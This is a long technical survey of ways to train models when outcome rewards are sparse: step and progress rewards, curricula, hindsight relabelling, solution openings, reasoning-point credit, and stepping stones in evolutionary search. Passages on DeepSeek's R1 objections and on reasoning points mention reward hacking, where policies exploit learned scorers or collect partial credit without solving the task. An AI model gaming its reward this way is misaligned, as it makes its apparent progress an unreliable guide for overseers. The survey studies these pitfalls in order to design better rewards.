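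It also covers only data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own attempts. It gives a method that learns efficiently from outcomes if the task has good coverage and the learner's set of candidate functions is rich enough. But it also describes a two-step task where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, a number roughly proportional to d² is enough. Step rewards can therefore be far more informative in principle, though nobody has shown that mathematics or programming resembles this task.

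Jia and colleagues also compare the two kinds of automatic step score. Using any policy's advantages as the only reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because the advantages over an attempt add up, on average, to the difference in performance between the policy in training and the policy that supplied them. Using success rates as rewards can make a worse policy come out best, and they construct a case where the loss is at least a third of the maximum reward. This supports Setlur and colleagues' use of advantages, although advantages can leave the best policy unchanged and still be uninformative, as they are with a prover that always succeeds.

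### What the large training recipes do

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores the end of each step. Setlur and colleagues report that automatic step scores in work of this kind improved results by only 1 to 2 percent over outcome reward models. DeepSeek later gave up step scores, and when it released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, it listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note.

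The R1 report gave three reasons why rewarding individual steps is difficult. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the policy takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek acknowledged that such scorers are good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues.

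Other groups have had the same difficulties. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting the text into steps by sentence, line break or explicit marker, and scoring the steps with a judging model, fixed rules or the policy's own uncertainty. None of these designs helped at any of the three model sizes tested, on either dataset. Scores that looked plausible for linear algebra were of little use for logic.

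DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, and Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi k1.5 both learned from a reward for the whole response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes outcome rewards as common in mathematics and coding and warns that step rewards are easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly. Developers who use step scores often add them to an outcome reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists one method that combines step scores with the results of software tests and another that adds them to a search agent's base reward.

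The choice of these recipes is weaker evidence against progress rewards than against step scores in general. DeepSeek's first two objections apply mainly to scores for correctness. A prover can continue from any point in the text without a definition of a correct step. The third objection applies to any learned scorer, including one that predicts progress. An overseer could avoid it by running the continuations afresh each time instead of training a model to predict them, but this would require several extra attempts at every step. On problems that neither the policy nor the prover can finish, those attempts would all fail too.

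## What helps when every attempt fails?

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a puzzle that it never solved and compared several ways to get learning started. The puzzle is a star-shaped network of numbered points, with ten branches leading out from a centre. The model receives a jumbled list of the links, along with the numbers of the centre and the point at the tip of one branch. It must write out the ten-point path from the centre to that tip. It earns a reward of 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else.

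The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it made five attempts at each puzzle. Plain training used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the policy's own success rate, and the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues use a prover's success rate instead. Best-of-N training rewards the policy for getting at least one of several attempts right, to encourage more varied attempts. All four methods stayed at zero, although the two that score steps ran for about five times as long as the others. All four did work on stars with three branches and paths of three points, which the starting model solved about 20 percent of the time.

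On the large stars, VinePPO scored every step zero because every continuation failed both before and after the step. A prover that can solve the puzzle avoids this problem, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained two, which solved about 65 and 85 percent of the large stars. Their step scores were nonzero about 50 and 60 percent of the time, respectively, but the policy still never solved a puzzle, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the policy, which would fit the condition that Setlur and colleagues proved. The scores were also noisy because each success rate came from only three continuations, so a useless step could earn a positive score by luck.

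The weaker prover had trained only on stars with five branches and paths of five points, but it still solved most of the large stars.

### Easy puzzles that teach the wrong method

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to plain training and changed only the data. When half the puzzles were stars with five branches of five points, the policy learned to solve the large stars as well. Easy stars with two branches of five points didn't help, and neither did those with five branches of two points. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, which is what a policy earns by solving all the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones.

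The model's written reasoning suggests why. After training with two-branch stars, the model often explored two branches and then chose an answer, even when there were ten branches. In a star with paths of two points, the target is next to the centre, so the model only had to look up a link. It showed no sign of following a branch to its tip, finding the wrong number there and going back to try another. Training with stars that have five branches of five points rewards that procedure, which works just as well with ten branches.

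An overseer may not know in advance which easy puzzles will teach the right method. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried mixing all four sizes in equal parts, and the policy learned to solve every size. Half of that training went on puzzles that had not helped when used alone, but this is a modest drawback if the overseer no longer has to choose between sizes.

The experiment used one small model and one artificial puzzle that requires no outside knowledge. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming. Their recipe also works only if the starting model can already solve some easy version of the task.

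### Starting small

Ordering tasks from easy to hard is an old idea in machine learning. Jeffrey Elman wrote in 1993 about "the importance of starting small" in training neural networks, and in 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the practice curriculum learning. In the supervised learning they studied, the model sees the right answer to each example, so it can learn something even from one that comes too early. Under an outcome reward, the policy learns nothing from a problem that is too hard, so the choice of tasks can determine whether it learns at all.

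Inventing easier tasks takes work, but an overseer can sometimes keep the same task and start the system closer to the goal. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, describes an early method called learning from easy missions, in which a robot starts close to its goal and then starts farther away in later tasks. The designers judged closeness by how large the goal looked in the robot's camera.

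In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues generate the starting points automatically. In one task, a simulated robot arm must slide a tight-fitting ring onto a peg. Training begins with the ring already in place. Random movements take it a little way off, and the policy learns to put it back. The procedure keeps the starting positions from which the policy succeeds 10 to 90 percent of the time and makes random movements from those to find new ones, gradually working outward. Each round also includes some earlier starting positions so that the policy doesn't forget them.

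When the arm trained from positions all over the area instead, it succeeded about 10 percent of the time with the ring and 2 percent on a similar task with a key and a lock. Almost all of those successes started with the ring already on the peg or the key close to its final position. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions.

Florensa and colleagues explain why a reward for closeness would be a poor substitute. An arm that earns reward for bringing the ring near the bottom of the peg learns to set it down beside the peg. To succeed, the arm has to lift the ring over the top, which first moves the ring farther from the bottom. Adding a distance penalty to their own method made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task.

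The method requires a simulator that can put the arm in any position, and one example of a finished state. Random actions must also be able to lead from the finished state back to the ordinary starting positions, which rules out tasks with irreversible steps. Even then, the generated positions can be unrepresentative. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that the policy may then overfit to them or the expansion may slow. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) takes the stages from demonstrations instead of random movements.

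### How hard should a practice task be?

A short calculation supports the range of 10 to 90 percent. Suppose a policy solves a task with probability p and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average reward is p, so a success has an advantage of 1 − p and a failure has −p. The average squared advantage, which indicates how strongly the task can move the policy, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

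This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The table also gives the share of groups of eight attempts that contain at least one success and one failure, since only those groups produce an update.

| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |

Standard GRPO weakens the preference for tasks of medium difficulty because it divides by the standard deviation. This makes the squared advantages in every mixed group average 1, whatever the value of p. Only the last column then matters, and it changes much less than p(1 − p) does as p rises from 10 to 50 percent.

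The calculation shows how much a policy can learn about the practice task, but not whether this will help with the task the overseer cares about. The two-branch stars gave the policy plenty of mixed groups, but it learned from them to give up after two branches. An easy task can be promising in the same sense as a failed attempt if training on it makes success on the hard task more likely, but a success rate near 50 percent doesn't guarantee this.

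### When easy tasks help and when they get in the way

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar puzzle can be unlearnable without easy examples. The puzzle has two separate chains of n points. The model is given all the links and a starting point, and has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain.

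A policy that guesses is right half the time, but on long chains, success has almost nothing to do with how well the policy moved. Suppose each step has a 10 percent chance of jumping to a random place. An attempt that needs three steps avoids jumping 73 percent of the time, but one that needs 100 steps avoids it less than once in 30,000 attempts. After a jump, the attempt is about equally likely to finish at either end, so training can't use the reward to tell good steps from bad ones.

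Ran-Milo and colleagues show that if a fixed share of the puzzles start within a few steps of the end, the policy learns to follow links one at a time, which then works from any starting point. The training time needed grows only as n². If every puzzle needs at least some fixed fraction of n steps, the policy stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proofs cover a simplified one-layer network that already has a slight preference for moving forward along a chain.

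They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which finding one variable requires working out others first. Training only on the hardest level, 15, gave 52.9 percent accuracy at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2 percent, and a mixture of levels 1 to 10, which had no examples as hard as the test, gave 91.6 percent. Training on only very simple examples failed.

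On ordinary mathematics problems, easy examples can do harm. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. It compared training the model on these problems alone, adding 256 easier problems that the model solved about 30 percent of the time, and adding about a thousand easier ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a single try, including new problems from AIME 2025, a high-school competition.

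| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 48.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard, 256 easier | 8.2 | 57.2 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easier | 2.2 | 61.9 |

The easier problems improved the competition score but reduced progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a policy's tendency to keep improving on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of those where it earns none. Dilution could also explain some of the loss. If training draws all problems equally often, adding a thousand easier problems leaves only about a fifth of the attempts for the hard ones. But with equal numbers of easier and hard problems, progress on the hard ones levelled off early and ended lower, whereas dilution alone should only have slowed it.

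A smaller experiment paired one hard problem with one easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning on the hard one. An equally easy problem that was closely related to the hard one did much less harm, if any. It is unclear whether the related problem helped, because the paper's text reports slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, while a figure caption reports slower learning.

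These results are compatible with the star experiment. The same procedure solves stars of different sizes, and the same is true of equations of different levels, whereas one competition problem may need an inequality and the next a trick with remainders. The starting conditions also differed. Plain training achieved nothing on the large stars, so mixing in easy puzzles could not make the result worse. The hard mathematics problems were occasionally solvable from the start. At the starting model's average success rate of 0.57 percent, up to about 11 of 256 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and Qu and colleagues saw that learning sped up quickly after a first lucky success. An overseer whose model has a similar success rate may do better to keep sampling the hard problems than to mix in unrelated easy ones.

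Qu and colleagues tried to make the model vary its attempts by rewarding randomness in its choice of words, allowing larger updates on rare successes, and rewarding it when at least one of several attempts succeeded. None of these methods made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

### Storing a miss as a hit

Suppose a robot hits a puck towards a target and the puck stops 20 centimetres short. The shot failed, but it would have succeeded if the goal had been the place where the puck stopped. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) store each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the attempt reached. This is called relabelling.

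The paper's first example is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The agent receives a random starting row and a random target row, and flips one bit at a time. A step earns 0 if it produces the target and −1 otherwise. With 40 bits there are more than a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent almost never gets any reward but −1.

For example, an agent might start at 0000 with a target of 1011. If it flips bits 2, 1, 4 and 2, it passes through 0100, 1100 and 1101 and ends at 1001, earning −1 at every step. Relabelling stores the attempt again with 1001 as the target. The last step, from 1101 to 1001, now earns 0, so the agent learns to flip bit 2 when the row is 1101 and the target is 1001. Because the network receives the target as an input, it can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the target and apply it to 1011 too. The agent solved rows of up to 13 bits without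 relabelling and up to 50 with it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard learning method solved none of these tasks but solved all of them almost perfectly with relabelling. Training with rewards based on the distance to the target failed with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it the wrong way reduced its reward.

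Relabelling worked best when each step was given four or eight new goals, chosen from positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the stored data still had its original goals. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found the same trade-off in a learner that plans by searching ahead. Too few relabelled samples made learning difficult, and too many made it unstable.

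Relabelling also works less well when the agent rarely gets near the real goals. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested it on moving a point through a space, and performance fell drastically as the number of dimensions increased. An attempt in which the robot never touches the box is an extreme case, because the only goal it reaches is leaving the box where it was.

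Relabelling can't be used for most tasks that developers set language models, because it requires a rule for turning any result into a goal which that result meets. A puck's final position can serve as the goal, but a failed proof doesn't prove some other theorem. A failed program does compute something, but a task written to match the program's mistakes would rarely be worth practising. The star puzzle is an exception, because a valid path to the wrong tip is a correct answer to the puzzle with that tip as its target. Prakash and Buvanesh did not try relabelling here. The reasoning in such an attempt would still refer to the old target, so an overseer would have to rewrite the reasoning or train on the path alone.

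How well relabelling works also depends on the training procedure. Andrychowicz and colleagues used methods that can learn from actions taken for another purpose, while GRPO normally learns from the current policy's latest attempts at the same problem. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapted relabelling to the family of methods that includes GRPO. On rows of eight bits, one version learned much sooner than the same method without relabelling, but got worse with further training. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization* reports that this approach made no progress with 50 bits, a size that the original form of relabelling handles well.

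### Starting partway through a known solution

If the overseer has a worked solution, the model can start from its opening steps, which puts it closer to the answer. Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, does this. For each hard problem, they cut a known solution at several evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the model, before training, succeeded at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the training prompts contained the problem, its opening and an instruction to build on it, and the other half contained only the problem. Training never rewarded the model for reproducing the opening.

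On the hard training problems, attempted without any help, POPE raised the success rate from 13.6 to 15.5 percent with one try and from 32.9 to 42.5 percent with 16 tries. It made the largest difference when the training mixture included about a thousand easier problems, raising the single-try rate on the hard ones from 2.2 to 14.0 percent. The gains were smaller on new problems. The success rate barely changed on AIME 2025 and rose from 37.0 to 40.5 percent on HMMT 2025, a harder competition.

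Training the model to imitate the human-written solutions worked much worse. The model then solved 2.0 percent of the hard problems on a single try, and its AIME score fell from 48.1 to 33.9 percent. Qu and colleagues think these solutions differ so much from the model's own reasoning that copying them disrupts abilities it already had.

Practice with an opening helps a model even when the opening is gone. Qu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model continuing from an opening often goes back over the earlier steps and redoes them in its own way. It would then learn to succeed from many points close to the start of the problem, and an unaided attempt only has to reach one of these. To test this, they told the model to continue without restating or recomputing anything in the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, as the explanation predicts.

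### Paying for the points an attempt reaches

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use the known solution only for scoring, so the policy never sees it. A language model turns each solution into a list of intermediate results, called reasoning points, which ends with the final answer. A second model reads the policy's attempt in four parts and counts how many points the attempt has reached by the end of each part. Each part is rewarded for the number of points it adds. If an attempt reaches three points in the first part and two more in the second, those parts earn 3 and 2, even if the attempt fails.

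A policy that found a shorter solution would skip some of the points, so Fu and colleagues also record which points depend on which others. An attempt that reaches a later point gets credit for the earlier ones it makes unnecessary, and an attempt that reaches the correct answer gets credit for the whole list.

As with a potential function, the rewards within an attempt add up to the amount reached at the end. But here a failed attempt keeps what it has earned, so two failures can receive different totals. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward if some policy can always reach the answer. This guarantee doesn't cover the ranking of imperfect policies. As with the fraction of tests passed, a policy that always reaches nine of ten points and never finishes earns more than one that solves the problem 80 percent of the time and otherwise reaches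 nothing. Adding the outcome reward to the points, as Fu and colleagues usually did, makes such reversals rarer.

The case for the method is strongest on long tasks. A policy that gets each part right 80 percent of the time completes a 20-part task 1.2 percent of the time and a 40-part task 0.013 percent of the time. When only the final outcome is rewarded, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update shrinks exponentially with the number of parts. Fu and colleagues prove that when each part is scored separately, the ratio shrinks far more slowly, or even grows if the parts are independent.

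They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on artificial word problems of three lengths. The table gives the percentage solved after equal amounts of training.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Points for the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points for each quarter | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

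Scoring each quarter had no advantage over the outcome reward on the short problems. On the longest problems, it doubled the success rate, but only with the right settings. The success rate fell from 19.1 percent to 6.3 percent without the added outcome reward, and to 7.1 percent with division by the standard deviation.

Fu and colleagues then studied 382 problems from Qu and colleagues' collection, on which the outcome reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. They trained on attempts of up to about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the figures are for attempts of up to about 16,000.

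| Training | Solved in one try | Solved in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning points | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The comparison with POPE may not be fair. Fu and colleagues gave it one-paragraph openings, while Qu and colleagues chose an opening for each problem that made success possible. Fu and colleagues also describe POPE as telling the model not to restate the opening, an instruction that Qu and colleagues found to weaken the effect. The method's advantage over plain GRPO is better supported, though the policy still solves only 3.5 percent of its problems. On less difficult mathematics problems, the method scored lower than plain GRPO on AIME 2025 but higher on HMMT 2025.

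The model that counts the points could easily reward the wrong things, so Fu and colleagues checked its counts against actual success. They gave the policy longer and longer openings of the known solution and measured how often it finished the problem from each. If the count measures promise, it should rise with that success rate. The check helped them choose a better prompt for the counting model.

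### What each method asks of the overseer

| Method | What the overseer must supply | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | Related tasks that the policy sometimes solves | The easy tasks reward a method that fails on the hard one |
| Starting near the goal | A finished state and a way to start from any state | Random actions can't lead back from the finished state |
| Relabelling | A rule that names a goal met by any result | Results don't correspond to goals worth practising |
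| Opening of a known solution | A solution and a check on the answer | The policy can't finish even with the opening |
| Reasoning points | A solution, a list of points and a model to count them | The count is wrong, or the policy collects points without finishing |

Easier tasks are simple to make when a program can generate them at any size, as with stars. Qu and colleagues note that most mathematics problems used in training already have a written solution, so the opening of a solution is easy to supply. But of 601 problems that the model had failed in 16 attempts, it solved only 382 when given the first ten paragraphs of a solution. Reasoning points don't depend on any attempt succeeding, so they could in principle give the model something to learn from on the other 219. Fu and colleagues trained only on the 382, so nobody knows yet whether reasoning points would help with the rest.

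A model can earn partial credit from software tests without a full solution, and this credit was enough to get Sun and colleagues' model started on puzzles it had never solved. If nobody has solved the problem, the overseer can't offer the start of a solution or count points toward one. The overseer can still set easier tasks, but choosing them means guessing which skills the eventual solution will need.

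## Do the steps that lead to a solution look like progress beforehand?

Charles Darwin reasoned that organs as complex as the eye could not have appeared all at once and must have evolved through many intermediate forms, some of which served a different purpose from the final one. Nobody picked those forms in advance. A stepping stone is an intermediate result that can lead to a solution, whether or not it resembles the solution. In experiments with evolving programs, researchers can check whether an overseer could have recognised the stepping stones at the time.

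### Programs that evolved a difficult function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors sometimes changed, removed or added an instruction in the offspring. Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Faster programs left more offspring, and a program could gain speed by reading two 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logic function.

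The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which outputs 1 where the two strings match and 0 where they differ. The only logic operation among the 26 available instructions was NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers wrote for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32. Eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16, with larger rewards for those that take more NANDs. A program gained nothing from an output with even one wrong bit, or from repeating a function.

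| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million in populations where every function earned a reward.

The 360 populations covered every way of removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 cases, so no single simpler function was necessary. If this holds elsewhere, an overseer who rewards intermediate skills doesn't have to choose exactly the right ones, provided the list is long enough.

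Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that can be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. This is a fair reply in biology, but the objection still matters to an overseer, because the experiment can't show how many difficult tasks have useful intermediate skills to reward.

### Steps that made things worse

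In one population, the researchers traced every change between the original program and the first one to perform EQU. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised the program's fitness (its expected rate of reproduction), 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that damaged form, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When the researchers reversed that harmful step in the program that performed EQU, it could no longer do so.

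Across the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five cases, and EQU depended on it in three of them.

*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), by Covert, Lenski and colleagues, later tested how much such mutations matter in the long run by replacing every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. Those populations ended up less fit than ordinary ones. According to Covert, the researchers also traced the ancestry of the most successful program in each of 50 ordinary populations and undid the harmful mutations one at a time. Over 45,000 generations per population, they found only 36 that had later turned into an advantage, and the populations needed 11 of those to keep evolving. The long-term benefit shrank or disappeared when mutations were much more or much less frequent.

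Harmful mutations don't always lead to improvement. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found it surprisingly common for a harmful mutation to become beneficial after later ones. But *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2011) describes two mutations in living yeast that were each beneficial alone but harmful together, so the yeast lines studied had one or the other but not both.

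An overseer who rewarded setbacks would mostly reinforce ordinary mistakes. Most mutations in these programs are harmful or neutral, and Covert considers it impossible to predict which harmful one will turn out to help. Selection worked against all the harmful mutations, and a few survived just long enough for the right mutation to follow. Still, the results suggest that a search can lose something by immediately discarding every candidate that scores a little worse than its parent.

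### A maze with a tempting dead end

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding closeness to a goal can keep a search from reaching it. They call such a reward deceptive because it leads the search away from the solution. The reward that taught a robot arm to set its ring down beside the peg was deceptive in this sense.

For example, suppose the goal in a small maze is four squares to the right of the start, along a corridor that a wall blocks after three squares. The only open route goes three squares up, four to the right and three down, which takes ten steps. An attempt that ends against the wall is one square from the goal, but getting there would take thirteen more steps, three back to the start and ten along the open route.

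Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards an attempt for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty score of an attempt x is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar attempts from the current population and an archive of attempts that were unusual when they first appeared. In their mazes, dist is the squared distance between the places where two attempts ended. Suppose k is 2, and four earlier attempts in the small maze ended one at the start and one on each of the three corridor squares.

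| Where a new attempt ends | Distance to goal | Steps still needed | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Start | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| One square up from the start | 4.1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Upper left corner | 5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Upper right corner | 3 | 3 | 11.5 |

If the reward is closeness to the goal, the dead end scores higher than every square in the table, and an attempt that correctly goes up from the start scores worse than one that never moves. Novelty search also rewards the first attempt to reach the dead end, but later attempts that end there get little reward.

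Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots with distance sensors and a compass pointing to the goal. A small neural network controlled each robot, and mutations changed the network and made it larger. The runs differed only in how the program chose which robots reproduced.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
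| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, rewarding closeness worked every time but took about three times as many attempts as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing robots at random. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), other researchers found that rewarding novelty solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs and an even harder one in 48, while rewarding closeness never solved either.

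The second task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. At first, every robot falls over, so a reward for distance favours whichever falls farthest. Walking requires swinging the legs back and forth, but a robot that does this may fall sooner. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until they run out, after which a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

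Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those rewarded for distance walked 2.88. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one rewarded for distance walked 6.8. This comparison is less fair than the one in the mazes, because the novelty score used the robot's position at every second and the distance reward used only its final position. Lehman and Stanley say adding the earlier positions to the distance reward would have favoured a particular style of walking.

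Doncieux and Laflaquière (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, offer an explanation of why novelty can serve as a proxy for promise. They show that novelty search tends to favour candidates whose descendants readily behave in new ways. Measuring that ability directly is usually impractical, but candidates that have it keep producing unusual offspring, which the novelty score rewards.

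### Breeding a skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each one. The user picked favourites from 15 candidates, and mutated offspring of those favourites became the next 15. Users could publish a picture for others to breed from. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the site set no particular goal and encouraged people to follow whatever they found interesting. They found butterflies, cars, faces and a well-known skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

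Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again, using a program that chose the parents by how closely each candidate matched the target image. They kept the same kind of network and the same mutations. Each run had 150 candidates per generation instead of 15, and up to 30,000 generations.

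| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one run that found the eye took 4,840 generations. Its intermediate images already resembled an eye, whereas the early images in the original lineage looked nothing like one.

One could blame the way the program compared images, but Woolley and Stanley argue that a better comparison would have made things worse, because it would have penalised the crescent and the doughnut even more heavily for not looking like a skull. They didn't test another measure, though, and their results suggest that part of the difficulty was finding a suitable network structure by mutation. Six of 20 runs failed to reproduce the Simple image, a randomly generated starting picture that needed no stepping stones.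 When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right structure and left evolution to adjust only the strengths of its connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient descent can reproduce Picbreeder images well if the network's structure is fixed in advance. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the error, which provides much more information than a single score for the whole image. The failed runs are therefore stronger evidence against aiming at a target through mutation and selection than against aiming at a target in general.

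How a network reached an image may still affect what it can do next, because a network that matches the image but is disorganised inside may be a poor starting point for anything else. The networks that matched the crescent in Woolley and Stanley's experiment used about 20 functions on average, compared with seven in the original. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that single neurons in Picbreeder networks often correspond to recognisable features, such as parts of a face, and that changing one connection tends to alter the whole image in a meaningful way. By contrast, it describes networks trained by gradient descent as more fragmented internally.

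### Rewarding a skill or a resemblance

The two lines of research are compatible because they tested different kinds of reward. Lenski and colleagues' programs evolved EQU only when intermediate steps were rewarded, but they gained speed for doing other tasks correctly, not for coming close to EQU. Lehman and Stanley's robots did better without a reward for getting closer to their goal.

XOR, which outputs 1 wherever two strings differ, is an example. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, EQU gives 1001 and XOR gives 0110. Every bit of the XOR output is wrong for EQU, so an overseer who rewarded the share of correct bits would give it 0, while a program that ignored its inputs and always output 1111 would get 0.5. Yet a program that computes XOR with four NANDs needs only one more to compute EQU. Lenski and colleagues multiplied a program's speed by 16 for computing XOR correctly. They didn't try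 rewarding the share of correct bits, but that would have had the same fault as rewarding closeness in the maze.

This is a reason for an overseer to give partial credit for parts of a failed program that work on their own. If the task is to analyse a data file, a function that reads the file correctly is useful even if the rest of the program fails. A final answer that happens to be close to the right number, however, may come from a method that won't lead to a solution.

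Somebody still has to choose which skills to reward. Lenski and colleagues rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except the trivial one that repeats its input, so they didn't have to know which ones would lead to EQU, but they did know that EQU belonged to that family. An overseer with an unsolved research problem may have no comparable list.

Splitting a goal into parts can also help, even without a reward for novelty. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divided a maze into regions and treated the reward earned in each region as a separate objective. A selection method that considers these objectives separately can keep a robot that does well in an out-of-the-way region even if its total reward is low. This method did better as the number of objectives grew, and with 16 or 64 it outperformed a standard method that deliberately preserves variety.

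### Deciding what counts as new

Novelty search can wander indefinitely if there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space and end somewhere new every time. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in only 2, so neither method worked well.

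They also described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of only the last, and novelty search did about as well as before. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that positions along a route through the hard maze are strongly correlated, so the extra measurements added little variety. The result therefore doesn't show that large behaviour spaces are harmless in general. When Kistemaker and Whiteson added irrelevant measurements to an artificial task, novelty search failed in up to 29 of 70 runs. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) similarly attributes a relatively poor result to a larger behaviour space with uncorrelated features.

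One remedy is to reward performance as well as novelty, as *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) does. Lehman and Stanley describe an independent maze experiment by Mouret in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both found more exact ones.

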